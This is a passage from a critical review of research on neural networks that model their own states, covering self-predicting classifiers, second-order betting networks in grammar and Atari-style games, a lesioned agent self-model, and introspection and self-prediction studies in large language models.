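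The errors are hard to interpret too. Kawato and Cortese list three possible causes of a mismatch between top-down predictions and bottom-up estimates. The region may be irrelevant to the situation, as vision is to an animal that smells a predator in total darkness. The model that makes the predictions may be badly trained, or the model that makes the estimates may not suit the material. A brain that registered only the size of the error couldn't tell which of these had caused it.

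Cleeremans adds an idea of his own about shortcuts. Suppose that a pathway computes its output in three stages, y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). A metarepresentation could learn to predict the output from the first stage alone:

g(f₁(x)) ≈ y

It could then deliver the answer before the pathway had finished. Cleeremans thinks this is how skills become automatic and why people lose access to the steps in between. This plausibly explains the speed, but it fits poorly with the rest of the theory, which says that metarepresentations make states conscious. Here, a well-trained one removes them from awareness. Besides, g only has to produce the answer, which it could do perfectly without representing anything about the pathway it replaces.

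### Three things a network can predict

Much of the difficulty comes from using the word "prediction" for different tasks. Each has its own loss, the quantity that training reduces.

| What the network predicts | Loss |
|---|---|
| Its next input, x | ‖x − x̂‖² |
| Its own hidden activity, h | L_task + λ‖h − ĥ‖² |
| Whether its answer is right (c = 1) or wrong (c = 0) | L_task + μ(c − q)² |

L_task is the loss on the network's main task, such as naming digits, and q is the probability the network assigns to its answer being correct. The constants λ and μ set how much the extra prediction counts.

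Suppose a network watches a video of someone writing a 7 and answers "1". It may still have a low loss on the input, because it predicts the next frame very well, and a low loss on its hidden activity, because it reproduces the hidden pattern that led to the wrong answer. Only the accuracy term reflects the mistake, and it is 0.81 if q was 0.9 and 0.01 if q was 0.1. Another network might estimate its accuracy well from a single number but be unable to reconstruct any of its hidden units.

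In 2007, Cleeremans and colleagues presented two simulations as metarepresentation. In one, a second-order network reconstructed a first-order network's hidden activity, and in the other it predicted the first-order network's accuracy. The second-order network's errors didn't change the first-order network in either simulation. When a single network both performs the task and predicts its own activity, learning to predict that activity can also change it. Researchers have since trained language models to predict their own answers, which are behaviour and not hidden activity.

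### Classifiers that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, studied this effect. They expected that a network would learn to make itself simpler if it had to predict its own hidden activity. They added outputs for this prediction to ordinary classifiers and trained them with the loss

L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n)‖â − a‖²

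where L_c is the classification loss, a holds the n activities to be predicted, â holds the predictions, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks.

| Task | Network | w_s | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 units | 1 to 50 | Little change in most versions |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18, a deep image network, with an extra hidden layer of 2,000 units | 0.5 to 2 | No improvement |
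| Positive and negative film reviews (IMDB) | Word codes and a hidden layer of 128 units | 100 or 500 | Slight improvement |

They trained each version ten times and compared it with networks that didn't predict themselves. On the digits, networks of the two smaller sizes broke down when w_s was 20 or 50, presumably because self-prediction interfered with the main task.

Before measuring complexity, Premakumar and colleagues removed the self-prediction outputs so that the networks they compared had the same structure. Their first measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrower spread means that more weights are close to zero, so some hidden units can have almost no effect on the output. Networks trained with self-prediction had a narrower spread in all three tasks, although on the photographs it didn't keep shrinking as w_s rose.

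The other measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), is roughly half the number of directions in which changing the weights changes the loss. Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^r for small ε, where r is the RLCT. If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², this volume is the area of a disc, πε, so r is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can vary freely, and r is ½. The second network is effectively simpler, although it has as many weights as the first. Networks with self-prediction generally had a lower RLCT, and it fell further as w_s rose.

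This is the clearer of the two results, but it may be partly an artefact. Nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for networks like these, so Premakumar and colleagues estimated it from how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights move slightly from their trained values. This works if the trained weights minimise that loss. But training minimised the sum of two losses, while the estimate used only the classification loss. If a small move can still lower the classification loss, the average rise is too small, and so is the estimate. A larger w_s would tend to make this worse. Premakumar and colleagues recognise the problem in the small networks that broke down. They also checked that the loss rose smoothly to a plateau, which should catch severe cases but might miss a mild bias.

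### Making activity easy to predict

In the digit and review networks, the self-prediction outputs received the very hidden activities that they had to predict. Leaving out constant terms, the prediction was ĥ = Wh, where W is a table of weights, so the self-prediction loss was

(w_s/n)‖Wh − h‖²

A network can bring this to zero by learning to copy, with a weight of 1 from each hidden unit to its own prediction and 0 everywhere else. It can also do so by switching off its hidden units, so that there is nothing left to predict. In between, it can restrict its activity to patterns that W already reproduces well. Only the classification loss stops it from going too far. (The photograph network also had to recover the input to its last hidden layer, so copying alone wouldn't have been enough there.)

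Copying gives the network no new information about itself. Simplifying can improve the score even when the predictions contain no information at all. Suppose that a hidden unit has an activity of 2 for half the digits and 4 for the others. A predictor that can't distinguish the digits does best by always predicting 3, which gives an average squared error of 1. If the network halves the unit's activity, the values become 1 and 2, the best constant prediction is 1.5, and the error falls to 0.25. The next layer can double its weights from that unit and give exactly the same answers. The predictor's error has dropped by 75%, but its predictions still contain no information about which digit the network is processing.

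Smaller activity can't fully explain Premakumar and colleagues' result, because doubling the weights in the final layer would have widened their spread, but the spread narrowed. The networks may have found simpler solutions, as Premakumar and colleagues suggest, or perhaps smaller activities led to smaller weight changes, since backpropagation multiplies each error signal by the activity of the sending unit. The outputs would then be less extreme, but accuracy could stay the same because it depends only on which output is largest. The paper doesn't report the size of the hidden activities, which would help to decide between these explanations.

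They also don't report how well the networks predicted themselves. A useful score would be the proportion of the variation in activity that the predictions explain:

1 − (average squared error / variance of the activity)

In the example above, this score is 0 before and after the activity halves. But simpler activity could raise this score too. A better test of self-knowledge would keep the classifier fixed by letting errors in self-prediction change W but not the hidden layer. Any improvement would then come from better prediction.

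It is also unclear whether the classifiers became simpler specifically because they predicted their own activity. Premakumar and colleagues didn't compare self-prediction with a different extra task, such as predicting another network's activity, or with a penalty on large activities. If either had simplified the classifiers just as much, the effect would be a general consequence of giving a network more to do, or of keeping its activity small. To show that self-prediction improved monitoring, they would have to test whether the networks became better at detecting their own mistakes.

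### Being predictable to others

Simplification may be more useful socially. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that a network that has made itself easy to predict should also be easier for others to predict, and so a better partner. They compare it to a lion in a group hunt, where each animal has to anticipate what the others will do. They didn't test this, but they could have by training a separate network to predict the classifiers' activity.

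Premakumar and colleagues connect the idea with attention schemas, an agent's models of its own attention. Michael Graziano, a co-author of the paper, has argued that the human brain has such a schema. Several groups have built one into artificial agents. Premakumar and colleagues report that agents with a schema controlled their attention better in studies including Wilterson and Graziano (2021). Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) found that a schema helped modestly when an agent worked alone and much more when several agents had to cooperate.

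These agents come closer to Cleeremans's theory than the classifiers do, because the self-model affects what the agent does next. But the self-model predicts only attention, and an agent can predict where its attention will go without estimating whether it has understood what it finds there. The larger benefit in groups fits the idea that self-models make agents predictable, but it would also appear if modeling its own attention helped an agent model the attention of others.

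### Learning from damage

The self-predicting classifiers learned about their normal activity. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) instead had a system learn what happens when parts of it are missing or replaced. This addresses the difficulty with the two motor areas, since removing a part can reveal whether it causes an effect or only precedes it.

Tomaszewski built a system of 24 components with known roles and hid those roles from the self-model, the part that had to learn about them. Some components were redundant, so removing either one alone did no harm but removing both did. Adding up the effects of single removals would miss this harm. The self-model learned from the measured effects of interventions on one or two components, and then had to predict the effects of interventions on pairs that were not in its training data.

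When the self-model learned from 56 pairs instead of 4, its average error over 30 runs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. As a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that each pair had the effect of some other pair. The error was then 0.074, compared with 0.014 for the correct records. The self-model must therefore have learned something about which components did what, beyond the typical size of the effects. Simplification can't explain this difference, because the shuffling changed only the records.

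The self-model identified redundant components well but was unreliable on synergistic pairs, whose combined effect is greater than their separate effects would suggest. When the system used its predictions to choose how to reorganise itself, its choices came 32% closer to the best available option than random choices did, but they weren't significantly better than choices based directly on remembered effects. In a separate test on photographs, a related method could predict which repairs would protect a network from damage, but it worked no better than trying out repairs directly with the same budget.

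## Adding and removing the second network in larger agents

Tomaszewski's system learned what its parts did by losing them, and researchers can study a second-order network in much the same way. They can train some agents with the network and some without it, which can show whether it changes what the first-order network learns. They can also remove it from a trained agent, but this shows only what the finished agent uses it for.

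*MAPS* (Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Learning) compared agents trained with and without a second-order network (Vargas, Kastel and colleagues, 2025). The group, which includes Pasquali and Cleeremans, first rebuilt the comparator networks that Pasquali and colleagues had used for blindsight and artificial grammar. They then added a similar second-order network to agents that learn to play games.

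### Gradual activation

In the 2010 networks, each answer took a single step. Vargas and colleagues let activity build up over 50 steps instead, using a cascade model that they take from work by McClelland and colleagues. At each step a unit keeps most of its old activity and adds a little of its new input:

aⱼ(t) = α Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ(t) + (1 − α)aⱼ(t − 1)

Vargas Mazuera's master's thesis, *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (2025), contains a later version of the paper and gives α as 0.02. If a unit starts at 0 and its weighted input stays at 1, its activity is 0.02 after one step, 0.18 after ten and 0.64 after 50.

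The cascade seems unlikely to give the second-order network better information, although the group expected it to. For units that receive a steady input, 50 small steps give 0.64 times the result of one ordinary step. In the version for games, according to the equations in the thesis, the hidden units begin with their full activity H, and each later step computes αH + (1 − α)H, which equals H, so the cascade changes nothing. Yet it seems to help in one of the games, so the program probably does something that the equations leave out, such as carrying activity over from one frame to the next.

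The other change concerns learning. In 2010, betting errors adjusted only the weights into the betting units. In the new design they also adjust the first-order network, so learning to bet can change how the network does its task. (The thesis is unclear about the first-order network's own loss. In words, it is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on hidden units that react sharply to small changes in the input. The formula beside it belongs to a different method, which compares pairs of hidden patterns.)

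To separate the effects of the two components, Vargas and colleagues trained six versions of each network:

| Setting | Second-order network | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | No | None |
| 2 | No | First-order network |
| 3 | Yes | None |
| 4 | Yes | First-order network |
| 5 | Yes | Second-order network |
| 6 | Yes | Both networks |

The paper uses the name MAPS for setting 6, while the thesis uses it for setting 4.

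### Better bets, similar answers

In the blindsight task, half of the 400 patterns contained only faint noise, and the other half also had one more active unit as the stimulus. Vargas and colleagues trained each version with 450 different random seeds. (The thesis gives the same results for 500 seeds.) The table shows the proportions of correct answers and correct bets on patterns without extra noise.

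| Setting | Answers | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 (cascade only) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 3 (second-order network only) | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 4 (both, cascade on first) | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 5 (both, cascade on second) | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 6 (both, cascade on both) | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Betting improved only with a second-order network, and a cascade in the first-order network made almost no difference to it. Answers improved significantly only with the cascade, and adding a second-order network brought no further gain. Vargas and colleagues accept that the cascade is mainly responsible for the better answers here.

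The improvement in betting is less impressive than it sounds. Settings 1 and 2 have no second-order network, so their bets presumably came from untrained units. The comparison therefore shows only that training helps, which was hardly in doubt. If a correct bet here means an advantageous wager, always betting high would have scored about 0.97 in the full system, well above 0.86.

The thesis adds a second significance test that seems to favour the second-order network. For setting 3, the original test gives a score of 0.77, far from significant, while the added test gives 5.27. With 500 seeds, the two tests should agree closely. Using the rounded means of 0.95 and 0.96 gives exactly the higher score, so the difference is most likely a rounding error.

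### The grammar bets and a constant bet

For the grammar task, Vargas and colleagues first trained the second-order network on random strings and then froze it, as in the 2010 work. The first-order network then learned grammatical strings for three epochs ("low awareness") or twelve ("high awareness"). After three epochs, accuracy was 0.54 for the baseline, 0.57 with only the second-order network, 0.61 with only the cascade and 0.62 with both. After twelve, the same four versions scored 0.63, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.65.

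The second-order network may have helped a little when training was short. Vargas and colleagues suggest that metacognition is most useful at that stage, but they also report that they disabled backpropagation through the second-order network during this training. If this is literally true, betting errors could not have reached the first-order network, and the gain from 0.54 to 0.57 must have another cause. The first-order network may have kept something from the earlier training on random strings.

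Without a trained second-order network, only 14% of bets were correct after three epochs and 38% after twelve, whereas random betting would be right about half the time. The simplest explanation for the 14% score is that the untrained units always placed the same bet, which was usually wrong. Always placing the opposite bet would then have scored 86% after three epochs, again without using any information about individual answers.

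The next table compares each trained network with the opposite constant bet, whose score is 1 minus the score of the untrained network with the same first-order cascade.

| Training | Cascade in first-order network | Untrained bets | Opposite constant bet | Trained bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three epochs | No | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Three epochs | Yes | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
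| Twelve epochs | No | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.59 and 0.61 |
| Twelve epochs | Yes | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.58 and 0.58 |

Only one of the eight trained versions beats the constant bet, by 0.01. The figures would make sense if the untrained units always bet high, high bets became correct more often as the first-order network learned, and the pretrained network had mostly learned to bet low.

This conclusion depends on how many test answers called for a high bet. The thesis doesn't give that number and states only that the proportions of the data follow the 2010 paper. The explanation also has a problem, because if a high bet was correct whenever the answer was right, high bets should have been correct on 54% of the baseline's answers after three epochs, not 14%. The program may have judged answers more strictly when scoring bets than when scoring accuracy, for example by requiring every letter of a string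 to be right. If the two standards were the same, the untrained units can't have always made the same bet, and the trained networks' 83% would be good evidence that their bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The hit rates and false-alarm rates would show whether they did.

Either way, the bets got worse as the first-order network learned more, falling from 0.82 to 0.58 in the full system. By contrast, the people in Persaud's experiment and the networks from 2010 bet better once they had learned the rules. Vargas and colleagues focus instead on how much each score exceeds the untrained score. That difference is larger after three epochs mainly because the untrained bets were so bad.

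### What counts as a good bet in a game

Games don't come with a list of correct actions, so Vargas and colleagues needed another way to decide when a bet was correct. They used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a ten-by-ten grid. The first-order network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. The program also reconstructs the screen from the network's hidden activity, so that the comparator can compare the reconstruction with the real screen.

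The target for the bet depends on a moving average of the rewards:

mₜ = 0.45rₜ + 0.55mₜ₋₁

bet high if rₜ > mₜ, low otherwise

Here rₜ is the latest reward. The agent is meant to be confident when it is doing better than usual. If the average was 0.3 and the agent has just earned a point, the new average is 0.45 + 0.165, or 0.615. The reward of 1 is above that, so a high bet is correct.

But in four of the five games, the reward at each step is either 0 or 1. A reward of 0 can never exceed an average of zeros and ones, and a reward of 1 always exceeds it once the average includes a single 0. The average therefore makes no difference. A high bet is correct whenever the agent has just earned a point, however well or badly it has been playing. (Seaquest, the fifth game, also gives a larger reward for rescuing six divers.)

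That is a poor measure of how good a decision was. In Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball towards a wall of bricks. A skilful save brings no reward until the ball reaches a brick several steps later, so the correct bet at the moment of the save is low. According to the equations, the second-order network doesn't receive the action that the agent chose. It can learn which screens, or which errors in reconstructing them, tend to go with points. This is knowledge about the game, so it is closer to type 1 than to type 2 performance.

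The bets also don't affect the agent's moves directly. They can help only during training, when betting errors train the hidden layer to represent whatever predicts a reward. An extra output that predicted rewards without any comparator might do the same. Another useful control would be to keep the second-order network but shuffle its targets, so that it still changed the hidden layer but had nothing to learn.

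### Five games, three seeds

Vargas and colleagues trained every version for 500,000 steps with three random seeds. The table shows average rewards in separate test games.

| Game | Baseline | Cascade only | Second-order network only | Both, with cascade throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 20.15 | 28.62 | 19.75 | 24.38 |
| Breakout | 5.82 | 6.10 | 5.78 | 6.79 |
| Seaquest | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.65 |
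| Asterix | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.91 | 1.38 |
| Freeway | 24.60 | 24.03 | 16.53 | 21.60 |

The results show no consistent pattern across games. In Seaquest, neither component helped on its own, but together they more than tripled the reward. In Asterix, the second-order network alone did best. In Space Invaders, the cascade did better alone than with a second-order network added throughout. In Freeway, the full system brought no gain.

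Vargas and colleagues suggest that the combination helps most in complex games with many moving opponents. Seaquest fits this description, since the player has to shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface for oxygen. But the agent's scores in Seaquest are very low. A hit earns one point, so the improvement from 0.48 to 1.65 is about one more hit per game, and an agent at that level has hardly begun to manage its oxygen.

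Three seeds are also very few. The paper treats a difference as significant when its score exceeds about 1.96, a threshold suited to large samples. With three seeds on each side, a t-test requires about 2.78. The full system's score is well above that for Seaquest (5.46) but only just above it for Space Invaders (2.89) and Asterix (2.80). With five comparisons against the baseline in each of five games, a few scores this close to the threshold could easily be due to chance.

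The thesis also reports a longer run of a million steps, and its Seaquest results are the best evidence in either document that a second-order network can improve first-order learning. The baseline earned a reward of 1.21, the cascade alone 0.76 and the second-order network alone 0.97. Combining a second-order network with a cascade in the first-order network raised the reward to 3.06, and using cascades in both networks raised it to 6.15, though results varied a good deal across the three seeds. In Space Invaders, the cascade alone again had an advantage.

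Vargas Mazuera overstates how well these agents compare with the original MinAtar research's actor-critic agent, in which one part chooses actions and another evaluates them. The thesis claims that MAPS is superior in every game because its T-scores are higher, but MAPS earned more in only three of the five games. The actor-critic agent earned more in Breakout and Space Invaders. A T-score divides the gain over the baseline by how much results vary across seeds, so a small, steady gain can produce a higher T-score than a large, variable one. In Space Invaders, MAPS earned 26.80 with a T-score of 5.05, while the actor-critic agent earned 59.26 with a T-score of 4.10.

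In the games, a second-order network adds less than 2% to the number of weights and about 7% to the training time. Adding a cascade to the first-order network as well brings training time to about ten times the baseline's. All versions played the same number of steps, and nobody tested whether the baseline would catch up if it played ten times as many.

### Other agents and earlier games

Vargas and colleagues also tried the second-order network in Melting Pot, a set of environments where several agents cooperate or compete. In one, agents gather apples that stop growing back if they take too many. In another, called Territory Inside Out, agents claim walls by painting them. The cascade required too much computation here, so the researchers compared only agents with and without a second-order network.

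The differences were mostly small. In the closed version of the apple game, the average reward rose from 18.9 to 20.6, and in a version that requires partners it rose from 28.1 to 28.7. The largest gain was in Territory Inside Out, from 63.5 to 76.5, and it persisted in a test with ten seeds. The group calls these results preliminary and acknowledges the smaller gains may be ordinary variation.

The thesis repeats the comparison with shorter training and includes the cascade, and its results justify their caution. This time the second-order network alone brought no significant gain in any of the four environments, and in Territory Inside Out it did slightly worse than the baseline (54.0 against 57.9). Adding the cascade lowered the reward there to 48.5. But in the apple game with partners, the combination earned 34.5, compared with 29.2 for the baseline and 27.2 for the cascade alone. Here,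 as in Seaquest, the two components seemed to help only together. In the closed version of the game, the cascade alone did slightly better than the combination.

The last test concerned catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses an old one because it changes the same weights. The agents learned Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Freeway in turn. While they learned each new game, a frozen copy of the network from the previous game served as a teacher. The loss combined three terms:

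L = λ₁L_task + λ₂L_weights + λ₃L_hidden

The first term is the loss on the new game. The second grows as the weights move away from the teacher's, and the third grows with hidden activity. A large λ₂ preserves performance on the old game but makes the new one hard to learn. In the main comparison, the three constants were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

The paper's abstract misleadingly calls the teacher a second-order network. The teacher is an old copy of the first-order network, and it neither bets nor represents the new network's states. The relevant comparison is between agents with and without betting units when all of them have a teacher. Those with betting units generally forgot less after one new game, especially with a cascade in the second-order network. According to the thesis, agents with a second-order network retained 45% of their old performance on average, with a spread of 31 percentage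 points, and 84% in the best case.

After two or more new games, performance fell to about the level of random play. Vargas and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the three constants, and they question how robust their method is. The abstract's claim that MAPS "prevents catastrophic forgetting more effectively" than the baseline is too strong, because MAPS delays the forgetting by one game at most.

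### Removing a self-model

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, removed a second-order network after training. In a small grid, the agent sees a faint cue of one of two types, then moves to one of two places to indicate which type it was. On half of the trials it also gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. With a lower confidence, the agent declines to bet.

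The agent has a recurrent layer of 64 units, which carries information from one step to the next, and a workspace with four memory slots. Another module, the self-model, receives 89 numbers: the recurrent activity, a summary of the workspace, the strengths of the seven possible actions and two measures of uncertainty. It doesn't receive the image directly. The self-model computes 64 numbers from its input, and these are the only input to the confidence output.

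The agent learned its actions by imitating a program that had access to the correct ones. Much like the betting units in the older simulations, the confidence output learned from labels that marked whether the agent's intended answer was right. Phua then tested 20 trained agents twice, once intact and once with all 64 outputs of the self-model set to zero.

| | Intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
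| Right answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type 2 ROC area | 0.92 | 0.50 |

After the lesion, the area was 0.50 for every agent, and confidence stayed close to 0.54 on every trial. Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight and considers it consistent with higher-order theories of consciousness.

### Could the lesion have had another result?

The confidence output is a fixed function of the self-model's activity z once training is over:

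c = f(z)

If z is always 0, c is always f(0). A constant can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the type 2 ROC area has to be 0.50. The answers couldn't get worse either, because the actions of Phua's agents depend on the workspace and not on the self-model. The difference of 0.3 percentage points probably comes from testing on different trials. Both results follow from how the agents were built, so we learn little from them about how the agents produce their answers.

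Phua acknowledges choosing this wiring so that the lesion would leave the task intact. In another version of the agent, the actions depend on the self-model, and the same lesion could ruin its answers. The separation between doing and knowing is therefore a property of the design. It can't support the claim that accurate confidence requires a self-model, because the experiment gives the confidence output no other source of information. Pasquali and colleagues had rejected a similar way of imitating blindsight for this reason.

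The score before the lesion is more informative, since training could have failed. An area of 0.92 means that the 89 numbers contain good information about whether the answer is right, and that the agent learned to use it. But the self-model might add nothing to that information, because the strengths of the actions alone could indicate how close the decision was, as the distance from zero did for Ana and her tilted lines.

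Some of Phua's controls for this experiment replace the self-model's activity with noise or shuffle it. These have much the same limitation as the zeros, because confidence that depends on noise or another trial's activity can't track the present answer. A more useful control replaces the self-model with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data that doesn't learn from right and wrong answers. If the learned self-model gives better confidence than this, its training must have extracted something that ordinary compression misses.

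One could test whether a self-model is necessary by removing it and training a new confidence output directly on the same 89 numbers. If the area returned to about 0.92, the separate module would be unnecessary. If the area stayed well below 0.92 even with a network of equal size and training, the self-model would be doing something a simpler output can't easily replace.

Partial lesions could reveal what the confidence depends on. An experimenter could replace one group of inputs to the self-model with its average and leave the others unchanged. If the area fell only when the action strengths and measures of uncertainty were replaced, the agent would be judging how strongly it favoured its answer. If the area fell when the workspace was replaced, the self-model would be using something about the remembered cue that the action strengths don't contain. The second result would matter more for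 Cleeremans's theory, which requires a system to learn about its representations and not just about its answers.

The most direct control lesion would damage units that both the answers and the confidence depend on. For example, one could silence 16 of the 64 recurrent units at random, measure how well the network answers and how well its confidence tracks its accuracy, and repeat with many different sets of units. Webb's simulation of blindsight was closer to such a test, because weakening the first layer could have harmed the answers as much as the confidence. Phua describes the self-model lesion as evidence for a double dissociation, but a double dissociation also requires damage that impairs the answers while confidence still separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

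Phua tested the intact self-model with the workspace switched off. One might expect the self-model to become falsely confident with nothing to monitor. The type 2 ROC area fell to 0.49, but this measure ignores the overall level of confidence, so one can't tell from it alone whether the agent was falsely confident or suitably doubtful.

In a separate experiment, Phua added noise to the workspace and measured how much the agents could tolerate before their accuracy fell to 75%. Agents with a self-model tolerated much more noise than agents with only a workspace. This advantage remained when the self-model was off and the actions depended directly on the workspace, so Phua warns against crediting only the self-model's compression, which could filter out noise. Training with a self-model may still have made the workspace more robust, if errors in confidence also changed the layers below. Training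 the same agent without those errors and repeating the noise test would test this explanation.

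## Self-reports of large language models

Phua could switch off the module that produced an agent's confidence. In a large language model, the same network answers a question and produces any report about the answer, so there is no such module to switch off. Researchers can therefore use these models to test whether a single network can learn about its own states without a separate observer.

A large language model is a connectionist network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a large amount of human writing, then train it further to give helpful answers. Because the writing includes many sentences like "I'm not certain, but I think it's Ottawa", a model can learn to express doubt convincingly even if nothing inside it tracks how likely it is to be wrong.

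### Two tests for a self-report

A model's correct report about itself counts as self-knowledge only if it depends on the internal state it describes, so that a change in the state changes the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for such models. The model may do so only because its developers trained it to, without using its current state.

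The report must also contain something that an outsider couldn't work out from the same text. Experimenters usually measure this with a second model:

advantage = accuracy of the self-report − accuracy of the outside model

A model's report can depend on its internal state and still be no more accurate than an outside observer's. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could judge its own sampling temperature, a setting that determines how randomly it chooses each token. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such judgements with those of outside models that saw only the prompt and the resulting sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), the self-reports were no more accurate. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was. A high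 temperature can make a sentence wilder, but anyone who reads the sentence can notice that. Similarly, a woman who realises she is drunk from a recording of her slurred speech has no better evidence than anyone else who hears it.

Even a report that passes both tests needn't involve metarepresentation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a network's activity exceeds a threshold. The message depends on the internal state, and an outsider couldn't infer it from the text, but the rule doesn't represent any of the network's representations. Lindsey makes metarepresentation a separate requirement and acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence for it.

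### Confidence in an answer

Work on confidence usually starts from Kadavath and colleagues (2022). *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) explains that models in this research predict whether they will get a factual question right before they answer it. They do well if their predictions are calibrated, meaning that the chances they give match how often they are right. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were reasonably well calibrated overall. They also compared models' predictions about themselves with predictions by other models, with mixed results that generally favoured self-knowledge. The models in this comparison were about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020).

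Most later comparisons have found the opposite. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence was about as informative about another model's performance as about its own, probably because many of the same questions are hard for different models. A model can learn that naming the capital of France is easier than naming the country's fortieth-largest town without any access to its own states. Mixing easy and hard questions can therefore inflate a model's metacognition scores, as it did for the people whose data Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed.

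*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Each model learned to predict whether its own answers and the other's were right. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting which were correct, including Llama's own. In another version of the test, the two models were about equally good at predicting either one's success. Qwen, the stronger model, may have just been better at checking answers.

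These comparisons could still hide some self-knowledge. Suppose that models A and B each get 80 out of 100 questions right, but their results differ on ten questions. If B predicts that A will be right exactly when B is, its predictions will be correct on 90 questions without any information about A, and wrong on the ten where they differ. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore restricts the test to questions where the models' results differ. When a model had an advantage in predicting itself, it was also especially good at predicting other models. This suggests that its representations were better in general, not that it had special access to its own states.

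Models might also have information about their uncertainty that they fail to express. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work in which models expressed their internal uncertainty more accurately after being told that they had good metacognition. Using the accuracy of their self-assessments as an extra training signal also helped. So some of the failure seems to be in how models put their uncertainty into words. But models learn from text which questions are hard, and this can explain most of the evidence on calibration.

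### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues asked about facts that training text is unlikely to contain, such as the second letter of the word a model would use to continue a given sentence. They trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of material, without writing out any reasoning.

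| Behaviour to predict | Self-prediction | Prediction by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, various short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, various short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whether it gives in to pressure | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

The first two rows are strong evidence of an advantage in self-prediction. Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so the gap can't come from one of them being more capable. More training didn't remove the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the models had to learn to predict themselves. Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32.6% of the time, and the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer.

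In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions would change when its behaviour did. They trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions must therefore depend on something that also determines the behaviour, rather than only on a memorised description of the earlier model.

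Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then extract the "u", just as a person can find out whether she would laugh at a joke by going through it in her head. Self-simulation would explain why the models failed to predict the length of a long answer or the main character of a story, which they could hardly generate in full before giving their prediction. It would also pass the outsider test, because the other model is a different network. But as Singh and colleagues point out, a network can simulate its own answer without representing any of its own representations.

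Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model might predict itself better than another model does merely because the two differ in training or design. They therefore compared very similar models, drawn from 21 open models with no special training in self-prediction. They asked the models about grammar and word prediction, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models actually assigned to words and sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model. This result doesn't contradict Binder's, which came from models trained in self-prediction, but it shows that models don't have the ability automatically.

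In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to explain their own internal workings better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable. Explanations of another model were also better when the two models were more alike, so having similar internal workings may account for a large part of the advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families. Written reasoning might have helped some models, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which doesn't produce any.

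In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), by contrast, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Capability may matter, since both models are small and Binder's weakest model, GPT-3.5, had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 percentage points. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is uncertain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results on privileged access mixed.

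*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training like Binder's, in four families of models including Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4, made the models better at predicting their answers to single prompts but not at describing how they tend to behave across situations. Self-simulation could explain this result too. A diner can look at a menu and predict that she will order the soup, yet fail to notice that she always picks the cheapest dish.

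### Labels made from activations

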